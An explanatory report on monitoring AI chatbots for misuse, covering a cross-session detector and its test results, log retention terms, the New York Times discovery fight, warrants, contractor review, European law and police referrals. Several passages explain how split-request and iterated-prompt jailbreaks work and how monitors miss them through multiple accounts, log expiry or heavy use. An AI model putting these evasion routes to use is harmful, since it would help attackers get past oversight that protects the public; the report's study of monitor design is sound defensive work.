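Magnet ignores the user's prompts because people can lie about their reasons. Mentioning a novel therefore doesn't change its assessment of the novelist who asks about poison. Magnet also ignores unsuccessful requests because a refusal provides no capability, so it would have ignored the blocked grant application that exposed the chikungunya network. Isak and Dressman recommend tracking intent separately so that an operator can use both signals.

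### The test on 336 scenarios

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors. The per-session detector evaluates each session separately. The compressed-history detector, based on Azarafrooz's method, selects the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attacks and sends them to a language model for one verdict. All three used Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The test set had equal numbers of attacks and harmless scenarios. The counts in the table are inferred from the published percentages, assuming 168 of each. Magnet's precision is calculated from its recall and F1.

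| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Per-session | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% | 75 | 3 |
| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% | 126 | 6 |

Looking across sessions clearly helped. Both detectors that did it caught at least 46 more attacks than the per-session detector. The evidence that Magnet is better than compressed history is much weaker, because Magnet caught only five more attacks and raised one fewer false alarm, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

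Magnet may have a clearer advantage when a history contains many repeated messages, which can push other evidence out of a short list. In a separate test on 100 attacks, heavy repetition reduced the compressed-history detector's recall from 59% to 43% and Magnet's from 73% to 66%. Repetition should not affect Magnet, because it combines capability marks with OR, so marking the same capability twice changes nothing. Its recall probably fell because the language model marked some capabilities inconsistently. The compressed-history detector's 59% before any repetition is also well below its 72.0% in the main test, another sign that results from tests of this size are unstable.

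### Magnet on real traffic

Precision on the balanced test set is a poor guide to precision in use, because attackers make up far less than half of real accounts. Magnet raised six false alarms in 168 harmless scenarios, a false-positive rate of 3.6%. If one account in 1,000 belonged to an attacker, only about 2% of Magnet's flags would be correct. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be as low as 1.3%, but even then only about 5% of flags would be correct.

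Real users could produce fewer false alarms than this, because some of the harmless scenarios were failed attacks, which probably look more suspicious than ordinary conversations. But real users could also produce more, because their accounts may have years of history.

Long histories are a problem because a logical OR never turns a 1 back into a 0. An innocent user might have a 1% chance per session of getting each of capabilities A to D, for unrelated and legitimate reasons. The table shows the chance that Magnet has flagged such a user at a threshold of three, assuming that the capabilities turn up independently.

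| Sessions | Chance of a flag |
|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.05% |
| 30 | 6% |
| 100 | 53% |
| 300 | 99% |

An innocent person who uses the system every day would almost certainly be flagged within a year. Raising the threshold to four only delays this, since the chance of a flag after 300 sessions would still be 82%. The risk is greatest for people whose work regularly involves such capabilities. A web developer might build login pages and write code that sends email, both of which can be parts of a phishing attack. Magnet also checks for many attacks at once, and each one gives an innocent user another way to reach a threshold.

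Shared accounts cause the same problem. Anthropic's report describes one account that turned out to belong to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Magnet would combine all the customers' capabilities as if they belonged to one person.

The opposite error occurs when one attacker uses several accounts, because Magnet keeps a separate record for each. Isak and Dressman assumed that attackers would not do this, and suggested linking accounts by payment method or device in future. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tests a monitor that groups similar transcripts from different accounts as they arrive and sends only rare, suspicious groups to a language model. It caught attacks earlier and had higher recall than a comparable standard monitor, with almost no delay for most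 traffic, but determined attackers could still hide some of the evidence. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), Sun, Zhao and colleagues warn that monitors of this kind fail when accounts cannot be linked reliably, and that combining unrelated users' requests can lead to wrongful blocks.

Like a signature detector, Magnet finds only attacks that experts have already described. Clio can reveal an unfamiliar pattern if many conversations share it, and hierarchical summarisation can report a harm that isn't on its list, so a provider has reason to use both alongside Magnet.

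*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts. The best monitors were good at recognising attacks that split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts (ROC-AUC 0.95), but all of them were poor at identifying when the harm began. A late flag is still useful to an investigator reading the log, but it cannot stop the model from answering the last part.

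### Letting old evidence expire

Deleting old entries is one way to reduce false flags. If Magnet counted only the last 30 days, the innocent user with one session a day would have a 6% chance of being over the threshold at any given time, compared with near certainty after a year with a full record. The chance of being flagged at some point during the year would be higher than 6%, because different capabilities would enter and leave the record. Deleting old entries would do little for an innocent user with ten sessions a day, who would still have 300 sessions on record.

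Expiry also helps patient attackers, because someone who obtained one capability a month would never have three on record. Azarafrooz similarly points out that detectors that drop the oldest messages when a history becomes too long may lose the early stages of an attack. A 90-day limit would catch more slow attacks, but it would raise the daily user's chance of being over the threshold to 47%.

A monitor could also keep the evidence but adjust for how much someone uses the system. In the example, three capabilities in five sessions would happen by chance to about one innocent user in 2,200, while three in 100 sessions would happen to more than half. The first account therefore deserves attention, and the second looks ordinary. This adjustment would protect heavy users without a time limit, but an attacker who used the system heavily would be harder to notice.

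A provider might prefer to delete the text after 30 days, partly for privacy, and keep only the rows of ones and zeros. Magnet could still detect slow attacks. But if the language model had marked a capability by mistake, neither a reviewer nor the user could check the row against what the AI had written.

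## The dispute over keeping and reading logs, 2025 to 2026

According to OpenAI's *API data usage policies*, from 1 March 2023 the company kept API data for at most 30 days to check for abuse, then deleted it unless the law required otherwise. It also stopped training models on this data unless the customer agreed. Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models through Azure, let some business customers apply for an exemption from prompt storage.

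Anthropic kept suspicious material much longer. Under its 2024 terms, set out in *How long do you store personal data?*, it could keep flagged prompts and answers from its consumer products for up to two years. It kept classifier scores from all its products for seven years.

### Current terms

The table gives the main terms as of late 2026. The OpenAI terms come from its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Your data*. The Anthropic terms come from its *How long do you store my data?*, *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and *Covered Models*.

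| Service | Ordinary prompts and answers | Flagged material | Zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer if security or the law requires it | No |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse logs | Longer if needed to protect the service or other people | With OpenAI's approval |
| Claude, personal accounts | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 | No |
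| Anthropic API, most models | Up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 | By agreement |
| Anthropic API, Fable and Mythos | At least 30 days | Longer during a safety investigation | Temporarily, for some users of Fable |

Google's limit for outside models such as Claude Fable is also 30 days, as is Microsoft's usual period for OpenAI models on Azure.

The 30-day period therefore applies differently to businesses and private users. A business that uses the API can expect OpenAI to delete its prompts after 30 days. If a private user never deleted a ChatGPT conversation from 2023, both the user and OpenAI still have it. Users can choose a temporary chat, which stays out of their history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

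Anthropic's two-year period starts with an automatic flag, so it also applies to false alarms, which could include the novelist's question about poison.

At OpenAI, authorised staff and contractors may read ChatGPT conversations for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user who asks for support, to handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, to improve the models. OpenAI logs each access. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read a business customer's stored conversations with Fable or Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after a flag, and the software records every access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

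Zero data retention has exceptions too. OpenAI keeps any image that its classifier flags as possibly showing child sexual abuse, so that a person can check it. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models when it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. After telling the customer in writing, it may store and read whatever its classifiers flag.

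### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT can reproduce its articles word for word. OpenAI's logs could show whether and how often this happened to real users, but OpenAI was erasing conversations that users had deleted.

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant output. The order covered temporary chats and API output that OpenAI would normally have deleted after 30 days, as Willison noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. It applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to most API customers.

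The preservation order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers were also exempt. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the company put the preserved material in a separate store that only a small legal and security team could access.

OpenAI called the order an overreach that rested on speculation and forced it to break its promises to users. The newspapers also had a reasonable concern that if someone used ChatGPT to read an article without paying and then deleted the chat, the evidence would be gone within a month.

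OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October, the company was still storing some data from April to September because the Times continued to demand it, though none from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. A chat that an American user deleted in June, expecting it to be erased within 30 days, may therefore still have been stored in October.

### Twenty million conversations

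The newspapers also wanted to see the logs. They first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). They later demanded 120 million, The Decoder reported, and OpenAI offered 20 million in response. The company drew that sample at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024.

In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations involving the newspapers' work. The newspapers asked for all 20 million, and on 7 November Judge Wang agreed. According to National Law Review, she considered even seemingly irrelevant logs necessary for a complete analysis. Her reasoning makes statistical sense, because measuring how often ChatGPT copies articles requires also counting the conversations in which it doesn't. A keyword search could also miss an answer that closely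 paraphrased an article without naming the newspaper.

OpenAI appealed. Its lawyers wrote in OpenAI's *Memorandum of law* (2025) that the newspapers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with their claims, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. Willison (2025) quotes a letter to the judge in which OpenAI argued that courts don't let people who sue Google read the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users.

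A spokesperson for the Times told Fox News that no user's privacy was at risk, because OpenAI would anonymise the chats itself and a protective order would restrict their use. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that the users had no say and that anonymising a conversation does not make it private.

Techdirt has a point, because a conversation can identify its author even without a name. A user might mention a rare illness, a small town and a job at the town's only school. Software that removes names and addresses will also miss some. If it left identifying details in one in 1,000 conversations, a sample of 20 million would contain 20,000 of them.

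OpenAI's position had weaknesses too. It had proposed a sample of this size before it objected to handing over the entire sample. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026), Stein found that Judge Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the documents. OpenAI complied and gave the newspapers access under controls meant to stop them from copying irrelevant material, as it explains in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*.

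Ten days after Stein's ruling, Judge Wang called the volume of OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them and remove less, as Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*. In March, she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

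In July, the newspapers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted billions of potentially relevant conversations or made them unsearchable, according to CADE Project's *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case*. Critics have therefore faulted OpenAI both for keeping too much and for keeping too little. These complaints are compatible because they come from different interests, users' control over their private chats and court opponents' need for evidence.

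### Warrants and government requests

In October 2025, Forbes reported on the first known federal search warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. According to Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, an undercover agent was talking online to the administrator of several websites that hosted child sexual abuse material when the administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers. Investigators then asked OpenAI to identify the account behind two specific prompts and to supply that account's other conversations, names, addresses and payment data, and OpenAI sent a spreadsheet in response.

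Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited. It targeted one person whom investigators already had good reason to suspect, and the long, specific answers made a mistaken match to another account very unlikely. The concern is that later warrants could be broader. US police have obtained "reverse warrants" ordering Google to identify everyone who searched for a certain phrase. A similar warrant for prompts might require a company to identify everyone who had asked about a particular poison, including novelists, students and worried parents as well as a murderer.

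Google received so many demands for location data that it stopped storing the location history of Android users. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI could make a similar technical change so that it could not search every account for a prompt. But such a change would also make it harder for a provider to investigate misuse that spans several accounts.

The number of government requests is small but growing quickly. The table combines figures from OpenAI's report for the second half of 2025 and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

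| Period | Account details | Prompts, answers or files | Emergencies | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

In the second half of 2024, the total was only 71. It has grown about elevenfold in eighteen months.

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for prompts, answers or files, affecting 84 accounts. That is roughly one account per ten million weekly ChatGPT users. It disclosed data for only one of the ten emergency requests. US national security requests are not in the table, because the law allows companies to report them only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported a range of 0 to 249 for that period.

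The figures also leave out civil lawsuits and the reports that OpenAI sends to the police on its own initiative. One order in the copyright case covered 20 million conversations, so counting only government requests would greatly underestimate the number of people whose privacy stored logs put at risk.

### Project Lily

Some people read chats for reasons unrelated to safety or the courts. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the answers (Cox, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*). Internal documents showed that the contractors were training the chatbot to flatter users less and to stop describing itself as if it were human. A person who works with the prompts said users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

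The contractors don't see usernames, but Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates past uses and where the person may live. OpenAI first runs a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information, but acknowledges that it can miss uncommon identifiers.

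404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users about this. The company did not answer before publication but later pointed to a help page. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies reviewed millions of chats without consent.

Project Lily contractors read ordinary conversations to improve the product, and users can avoid this by turning off model improvement. Safety reviewers, by contrast, open conversations that seem dangerous, and users cannot opt out. Anthropic also has people review chats for model improvement, but only chats from users who have turned the setting on, and it says it removes account identifiers first.

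Users may well not see the difference, because in both cases a stranger reads a conversation that felt private. OpenAI lists both purposes in one sentence of the same help page. The companies also use material from one activity for the other. Anthropic tells users in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* that sharing their chats will make its detection systems more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations.

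ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in Anthropic's privacy policy that lets the company use flagged conversations to improve its models even if the user has opted out of training. The permitted purposes include detecting harmful content and conducting AI safety research. A conversation flagged by mistake can therefore be used for these purposes despite the user's opt-out.

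### What European law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that logs personal data must specify its purposes when it collects the data, and it cannot later use the data for an incompatible purpose. It must collect only what it needs for those purposes and keep the data no longer than necessary. A company could therefore justify keeping a log for 30 days to investigate attacks, but that reason alone would not justify using the log for advertising.

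These limits constrain a company less if it lists broad purposes from the start. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists improving and developing its services and conducting research among its purposes. That wording could cover Project Lily, but OpenAI still needs a legal basis for the project and must tell users about it clearly.

Constantin argues that a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, EDPS v SRB, makes this duty stricter. The court held that an organisation must inform people when it collects their data, even if whoever later receives the data cannot identify them. OpenAI would therefore still have to tell users in advance, even if it removed usernames before contractors saw a chat. The case was about an EU agency, and agencies follow a separate regulation from companies, but the two are very similar, so the reasoning probably applies to companies as well.

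The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Where the law allows such a decision, the person can usually ask for human intervention and contest the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if another organisation relies on it heavily. Having an employee approve every suspension based on a threat score might therefore not satisfy the law. Losing a chatbot account may not be a serious enough effect for a casual user, but it could be for a programmer whose business depends on the account.

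The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires some companies to keep logs. High-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must automatically record events that help people trace faults and monitor the system. The companies that supply and use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. An employer that builds a screening tool on a provider's API therefore cannot rely on the provider's 30-day log.

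The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties do not generally apply to ordinary chatbots, so a provider cannot cite them as a reason to store everyone's conversations. A log of events also does not have to contain the full text of every prompt.

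### The argument over Fable and Mythos

In June 2026, Anthropic ended zero data retention for its strongest models. Businesses that wanted to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, even if they used the models through another company's cloud. Anthropic argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In one jailbreak method, for example, an attacker makes small changes to the same prompt, hundreds of times if necessary, until a version works.

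Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the company acknowledged that it could lose business, especially if competitors did not follow. That month, OpenAI announced that it would not. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, which works as follows:

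1. The customer stores the prompts and answers on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
2. Automated systems look for signs of misuse across related interactions.
3. If they find any, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity, but its staff don't see the text.
4. The customer gets the full alert and can investigate. If it wants to appeal, it can choose to show OpenAI the relevant text.

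Soon afterwards, Anthropic announced a similar system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. More than 100 customers had helped to design it, and many of those in regulated industries had struggled to use a model that required data retention. The customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account, and Anthropic's software sends any flags to the customer's staff. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal applications.

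CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. Anthropic still keeps prompts to these models for at least 30 days by default, and the temporary exemption covers Fable but not Mythos. These systems also don't help private users. Axios reports that OpenAI designed its version for eligible businesses, not for people with Free, Plus, Go or Pro accounts. Private users still have to trust OpenAI with their conversations, while a business such as a bank can keep its own logs.

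### What each technical answer gives up

Redacted logs keep the conversation but remove details that identify the user, and those details may be needed to understand the conversation. If a user writes "I'm going to make Daniel pay for this on Friday", a reviewer who sees only "I'm going to make [PERSON_1] pay for this on [DATE_1]" cannot tell how soon a possible threat might be carried out. Earlier messages might show that Daniel is a flatmate who owes rent, but only if the software has left enough of them readable. OpenAI's trouble in the copyright case shows that people who redact logs and people who have to use them can disagree greatly about how much to remove.

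A provider can also delete the text and keep only the scores. Anthropic's terms already allow it to keep scores for flagged conversations for five years after deleting the text. Nobody could then reread a conversation to check whether the classifier was right. Old scores are also hard to compare with new ones once the provider replaces the classifier. Scores can be sensitive too, because someone who sees a score of 0.92 for self-harm could infer something about the person's health, whether or not the score is accurate.

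Automatic review without human readers keeps the text away from the provider's staff. Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers are still useful for confirming real misuse and dismissing false alarms. Its solution is to give this job to the customer's employees, who may already have clearance to read legal or medical records.

That works well when a thief has stolen a bank's password, because the bank wants to catch the thief, but it works badly when the customer is responsible for the misuse. The platform that gave scientists access to Claude for chikungunya research used a service with zero data retention, and its developers would have been very unlikely to report themselves. Under OpenAI's system, OpenAI would at least learn the category and severity of the alert and could act on them, but it would have to do so without reading the evidence.

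OpenAI's plans for private users are less definite. In November 2025, during the fight over the 20 million chats, it said its long-term plans included client-side encryption for ChatGPT, in which the user's device encrypts messages before sending them. According to OpenAI, the planned features would make conversations inaccessible to anyone else, "even OpenAI". Fully automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small team of human reviewers.

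Those two promises are difficult to reconcile. The model has to process readable text to answer, so the software must decrypt the messages somewhere, perhaps in protected hardware that OpenAI's staff cannot inspect. If reviewers can read serious cases, the system also needs a way to release the text to them. The strength of the protection would depend on who controls that mechanism and whether a court could order OpenAI to use it more widely.

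Suppose 20 of 10 million conversations contain a serious threat, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly escalates one harmless conversation in 100,000. Reviewers would receive 18 real threats and about 100 harmless conversations. Because threats are so rare, most of the people whose encrypted chats OpenAI opened would be innocent. Still, reviewers would read only about 118 of the 10 million conversations, and staff could no longer read the rest, as they now can for several other reasons.

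### How long to keep a log

The best argument for long retention is that patient attackers can outlast a short retention period. Investigations may also begin months after the event, when a victim comes forward or another company shares evidence. Long retention can also protect users. Someone who loses an account because of a mistaken flag needs the original conversation to prove the mistake, and a family that believes a chatbot's answers contributed to a death needs the conversation as evidence.

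The best argument for keeping nothing is that a company cannot guarantee how others will use what it stores. OpenAI promised to remove deleted chats within 30 days, but a judge ordered it to keep them. Customers with zero data retention escaped the order because their prompts no longer existed. Pfefferkorn describes the problem as "if you keep it, they will come". These customers are still monitored, because real-time classifiers check every exchange even when the provider stores nothing.

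Neither argument justifies keeping all logs for the same length of time. Real-time checks alone would miss the campaigns and split tasks that investigators have found in stored logs, so keeping no logs would be a real risk with the most capable models. But Anthropic required only 30 days of retention for the models it considered most dangerous, so keeping unflagged conversations for years is hard to defend on safety grounds.

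Providers keep individual users' chats for years mainly because people like to return to them. They could instead delete chats after 30 days unless the user saves them. ChatGPT's temporary chats come close to this, but users have to choose that option before the conversation begins, often before they know how personal it will become.

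## From a flag to a reviewer to the police, 2025 to 2026

In August 2025, OpenAI disclosed that it might report ChatGPT users to the police on its own initiative. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, software sends a conversation to human reviewers when a user appears to be planning to harm others, and the company can report that user if a reviewer finds an imminent threat. The disclosure came amid news coverage of violence linked to chatbots, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut.

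Two months earlier, OpenAI's staff had discussed a user whose case would later change the policy.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge killed two family members at home and six people at a school, five of them students, and then committed suicide. The attacker had been asking ChatGPT about mass murder for months, according to Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article.

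Owen and Hayes (2026) told two government ministers in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that OpenAI's software had flagged the attacker's conversations several times in June 2025, and that employees had debated whether to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account that month but did not contact the police until after the shooting.

The rule OpenAI published in August 2025 required an imminent threat. More than seven months passed between the ban and the attack, so the company could have applied the rule correctly and still missed a future killer. The ban showed that OpenAI considered the user dangerous enough to remove, but nobody outside the company knew this.

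Sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. The Logic quotes the letter as promising that under an "enhanced law enforcement referral protocol", OpenAI would now report the account it had banned in June. Global News asked exactly when the company had changed its criteria and got no answer. The date matters because if OpenAI had changed them before the shooting, it could have reviewed the banned account again under the new criteria.

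Solomon had already said that "of course a failure" occurred (Taylor, 2026, *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge*). In March, he asked OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether the national police should see it (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Without such a review, a new threshold protects people only from users whom the software flags after the change.

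OpenAI's leadership apologised publicly for not alerting the authorities. In September, the government of British Columbia sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they knew about the conversations and failed to prevent the attack. Victims' families have also sued. In October, US authorities charged a man from Washington State with helping to plan the shooting, so OpenAI may not have been the only one with evidence of the danger.

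### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI published a fuller account of its process in April 2026:

1. Software looks for signs of harm using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of a file with those of known illegal images.
2. Trained staff read the flagged exchange in context. They can dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on.
3. If the case shows signs of serious real-world harm, investigators assess the risk using what OpenAI calls structured criteria. Only a limited subset of cases gets this far.
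4. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

The two conditions in the last step, credibility and imminence, are separate. Somebody with a gun and a grievance but no date in mind may be a credible threat without being an imminent one. An exhausted parent who writes "I'm going to kill these kids if they don't go to sleep" describes something imminent, but hardly any reviewer would find it credible.

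A report to the police does not require a named target, means and time. This gives reviewers more discretion and probably matters most in cases like Tumbler Ridge. Mental health and behavioural experts advise on difficult cases, but the April document does not list the structured criteria, so users cannot know what would lead to a report.

OpenAI may also contact people other than the police. If reviewers find signs of acute distress in a teenager's account, the company may notify a parent whose account is linked to it. In April, OpenAI was preparing to let adults name a trusted contact.

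### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI said on its website that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals" in the third quarter, or a little more than two a day. If ChatGPT had a billion weekly users, that would be about one referral for every five million of them.

The post omits nearly everything needed to interpret the number of referrals. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, it does not give the countries and agencies that received the referrals, the number of arrests or charges, the total for any earlier quarter, or the number of conversations the cases came from. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that OpenAI gave no figures for banned accounts or chats ended. Two referrals a day could mean that few users are dangerous, that the threshold is high, or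 that reviewers do not reach every case in time.

The figure suggests that OpenAI now makes most urgent disclosures on its own initiative, since governments sent it only 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026.

OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports as evidence. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accused of talking to ChatGPT over two months about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

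Brazilian authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's answers.

The complaint is serious. If ChatGPT asked a leading question or suggested part of a plan, the user's words could read very differently in that context. A police officer who reads only the prompts also can't tell whether the user accepted or rejected a suggestion.

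The prompts seem to have been both alarming and confused. Khaberni (2026), a Jordanian news site, quotes the man as saying that he had offered someone 50,000 to kill him and his son, and that the other person refused because a child was involved. That statement is a good reason to call the police. The site also quotes him as wanting to know where his urge to kill people came from, which is something a person might ask a therapist.

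OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. Rijo points out that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans. The most useful figures would be how often the police found a weapon or a plan, how often they found neither, and how often they did nothing.

### Two Claude users

Anthropic made at least two similar reports in 2026. Brinsa (2026) describes both in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, drawing on local news and police documents.

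On a Friday afternoon in August, a man told Claude he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned the account and notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man told The San Francisco Standard he had been joking. When the newspaper reported this in September, the police had not arrested him and he faced no charges.

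About six weeks after the San Francisco threat, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and the company told the police. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge for making a written threat (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). According to the sheriff, the woman told investigators that she used Claude like a diary.

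Both users named a target and mentioned a gun, so a report was reasonable in each case. Brinsa does not argue that Anthropic should have stayed quiet. A few days after the San Francisco messages, security guards at Anthropic's offices stopped a visitor who said an executive would be killed.

The timing in San Francisco is harder to defend. More than three and a half days, including a weekend, passed between the message and the call to the police. A spokesperson said the process had worked as intended, but a man who really had bought a rifle to kill someone could have done so by Sunday. The threat was also against Anthropic's own staff. Without figures for threats against other people, nobody outside the company can tell whether it handles those threats the same way.

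A threat usually frightens someone because it reaches the target or a person who might warn the target. In the Florida case, only Claude would have read the threat if Anthropic's software had not flagged it. The threat is therefore weaker evidence that the woman wanted to frighten anyone, but writing it only to Claude is no evidence that she would not have carried it out.

Brinsa mainly criticizes Anthropic's policies for describing what the company may do but not who decides, how quickly, or by what standard. *AI Accomplices?*, a paper by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno, examines such disclosures about violent content on the websites of Anthropic, Baidu and Meta. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published it on 23 November 2026. The three companies did not include OpenAI, which has described its process in more detail.

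### When the software should hand over a case

No company could pay people to read every prompt, so software has to choose which ones they see. The simplest rule is to send a prompt to a reviewer when the review costs less than the expected loss from a mistake.

Suppose the software is right with probability p. An error costs M, a review costs R, and the reviewer is never wrong. Trusting the software has an expected cost of (1 − p) × M, and asking the reviewer costs R. The system should therefore hand over the case when:

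(1 − p) × M > R, which is the same as p < 1 − R/M

If a review costs $2 and an error costs $100, the software should hand over any case in which its confidence is below 0.98. At a confidence of 0.95, the expected loss is $5, so spending $2 on a review saves $3. At 0.99, the expected loss is $1, which is less than the review costs.

Reviewers make mistakes. If they catch only 80% of the software's errors and introduce none of their own, a review prevents less harm and the cut-off falls to 1 − 2/80, or 0.975. A company with poor reviewers should therefore send them slightly fewer cases, which is a reason to train them better.

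The rule stops being practical when lives are at stake. If a missed attack costs the equivalent of $10 million, the software should send every case to a reviewer unless it is at least 99.99998% sure that no attack will follow. Almost every angry conversation would then go to a reviewer. Because the number of reviewers limits how many cases they can read, the company has to rank the cases and decide how far down the list to go.

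The rule also depends on knowing p, and a language model's own statement of confidence is a poor guide to it. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small second model to predict when a language model's moderation decision was wrong. The language model answers with one digit: 0 for no violation, 1 for a violation, 2 if it lacks evidence, and 3 if the policy is unclear. The second model then uses three kinds of information:

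- the probabilities that the language model gave to the possible answers
- the confidence it reported
- whether it answered 2 or 3

The last two digits also help route cases. A case marked 2 can go to a senior reviewer. A case marked 3 may show that the company needs to rewrite its policy, and a reviewer following the same unclear policy would not do much better than the software.

Bachar and colleagues tested the method on the public dataset that OpenAI released with its 2022 moderation classifier. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini on about 900 decisions, 150 of them wrong. The numbers of missed errors follow from the published F1 scores, and the last column gives the total cost of reviews and missed errors.

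| Rule | Cases reviewed | Errors missed | Published cost | Reviews plus missed errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Never review | 0 | 150 | $127 | $127 |
| Best older rule | 331 | 33 | $132 | about $207 |
| Second model | 148 | 45 | $38 | about $118 |

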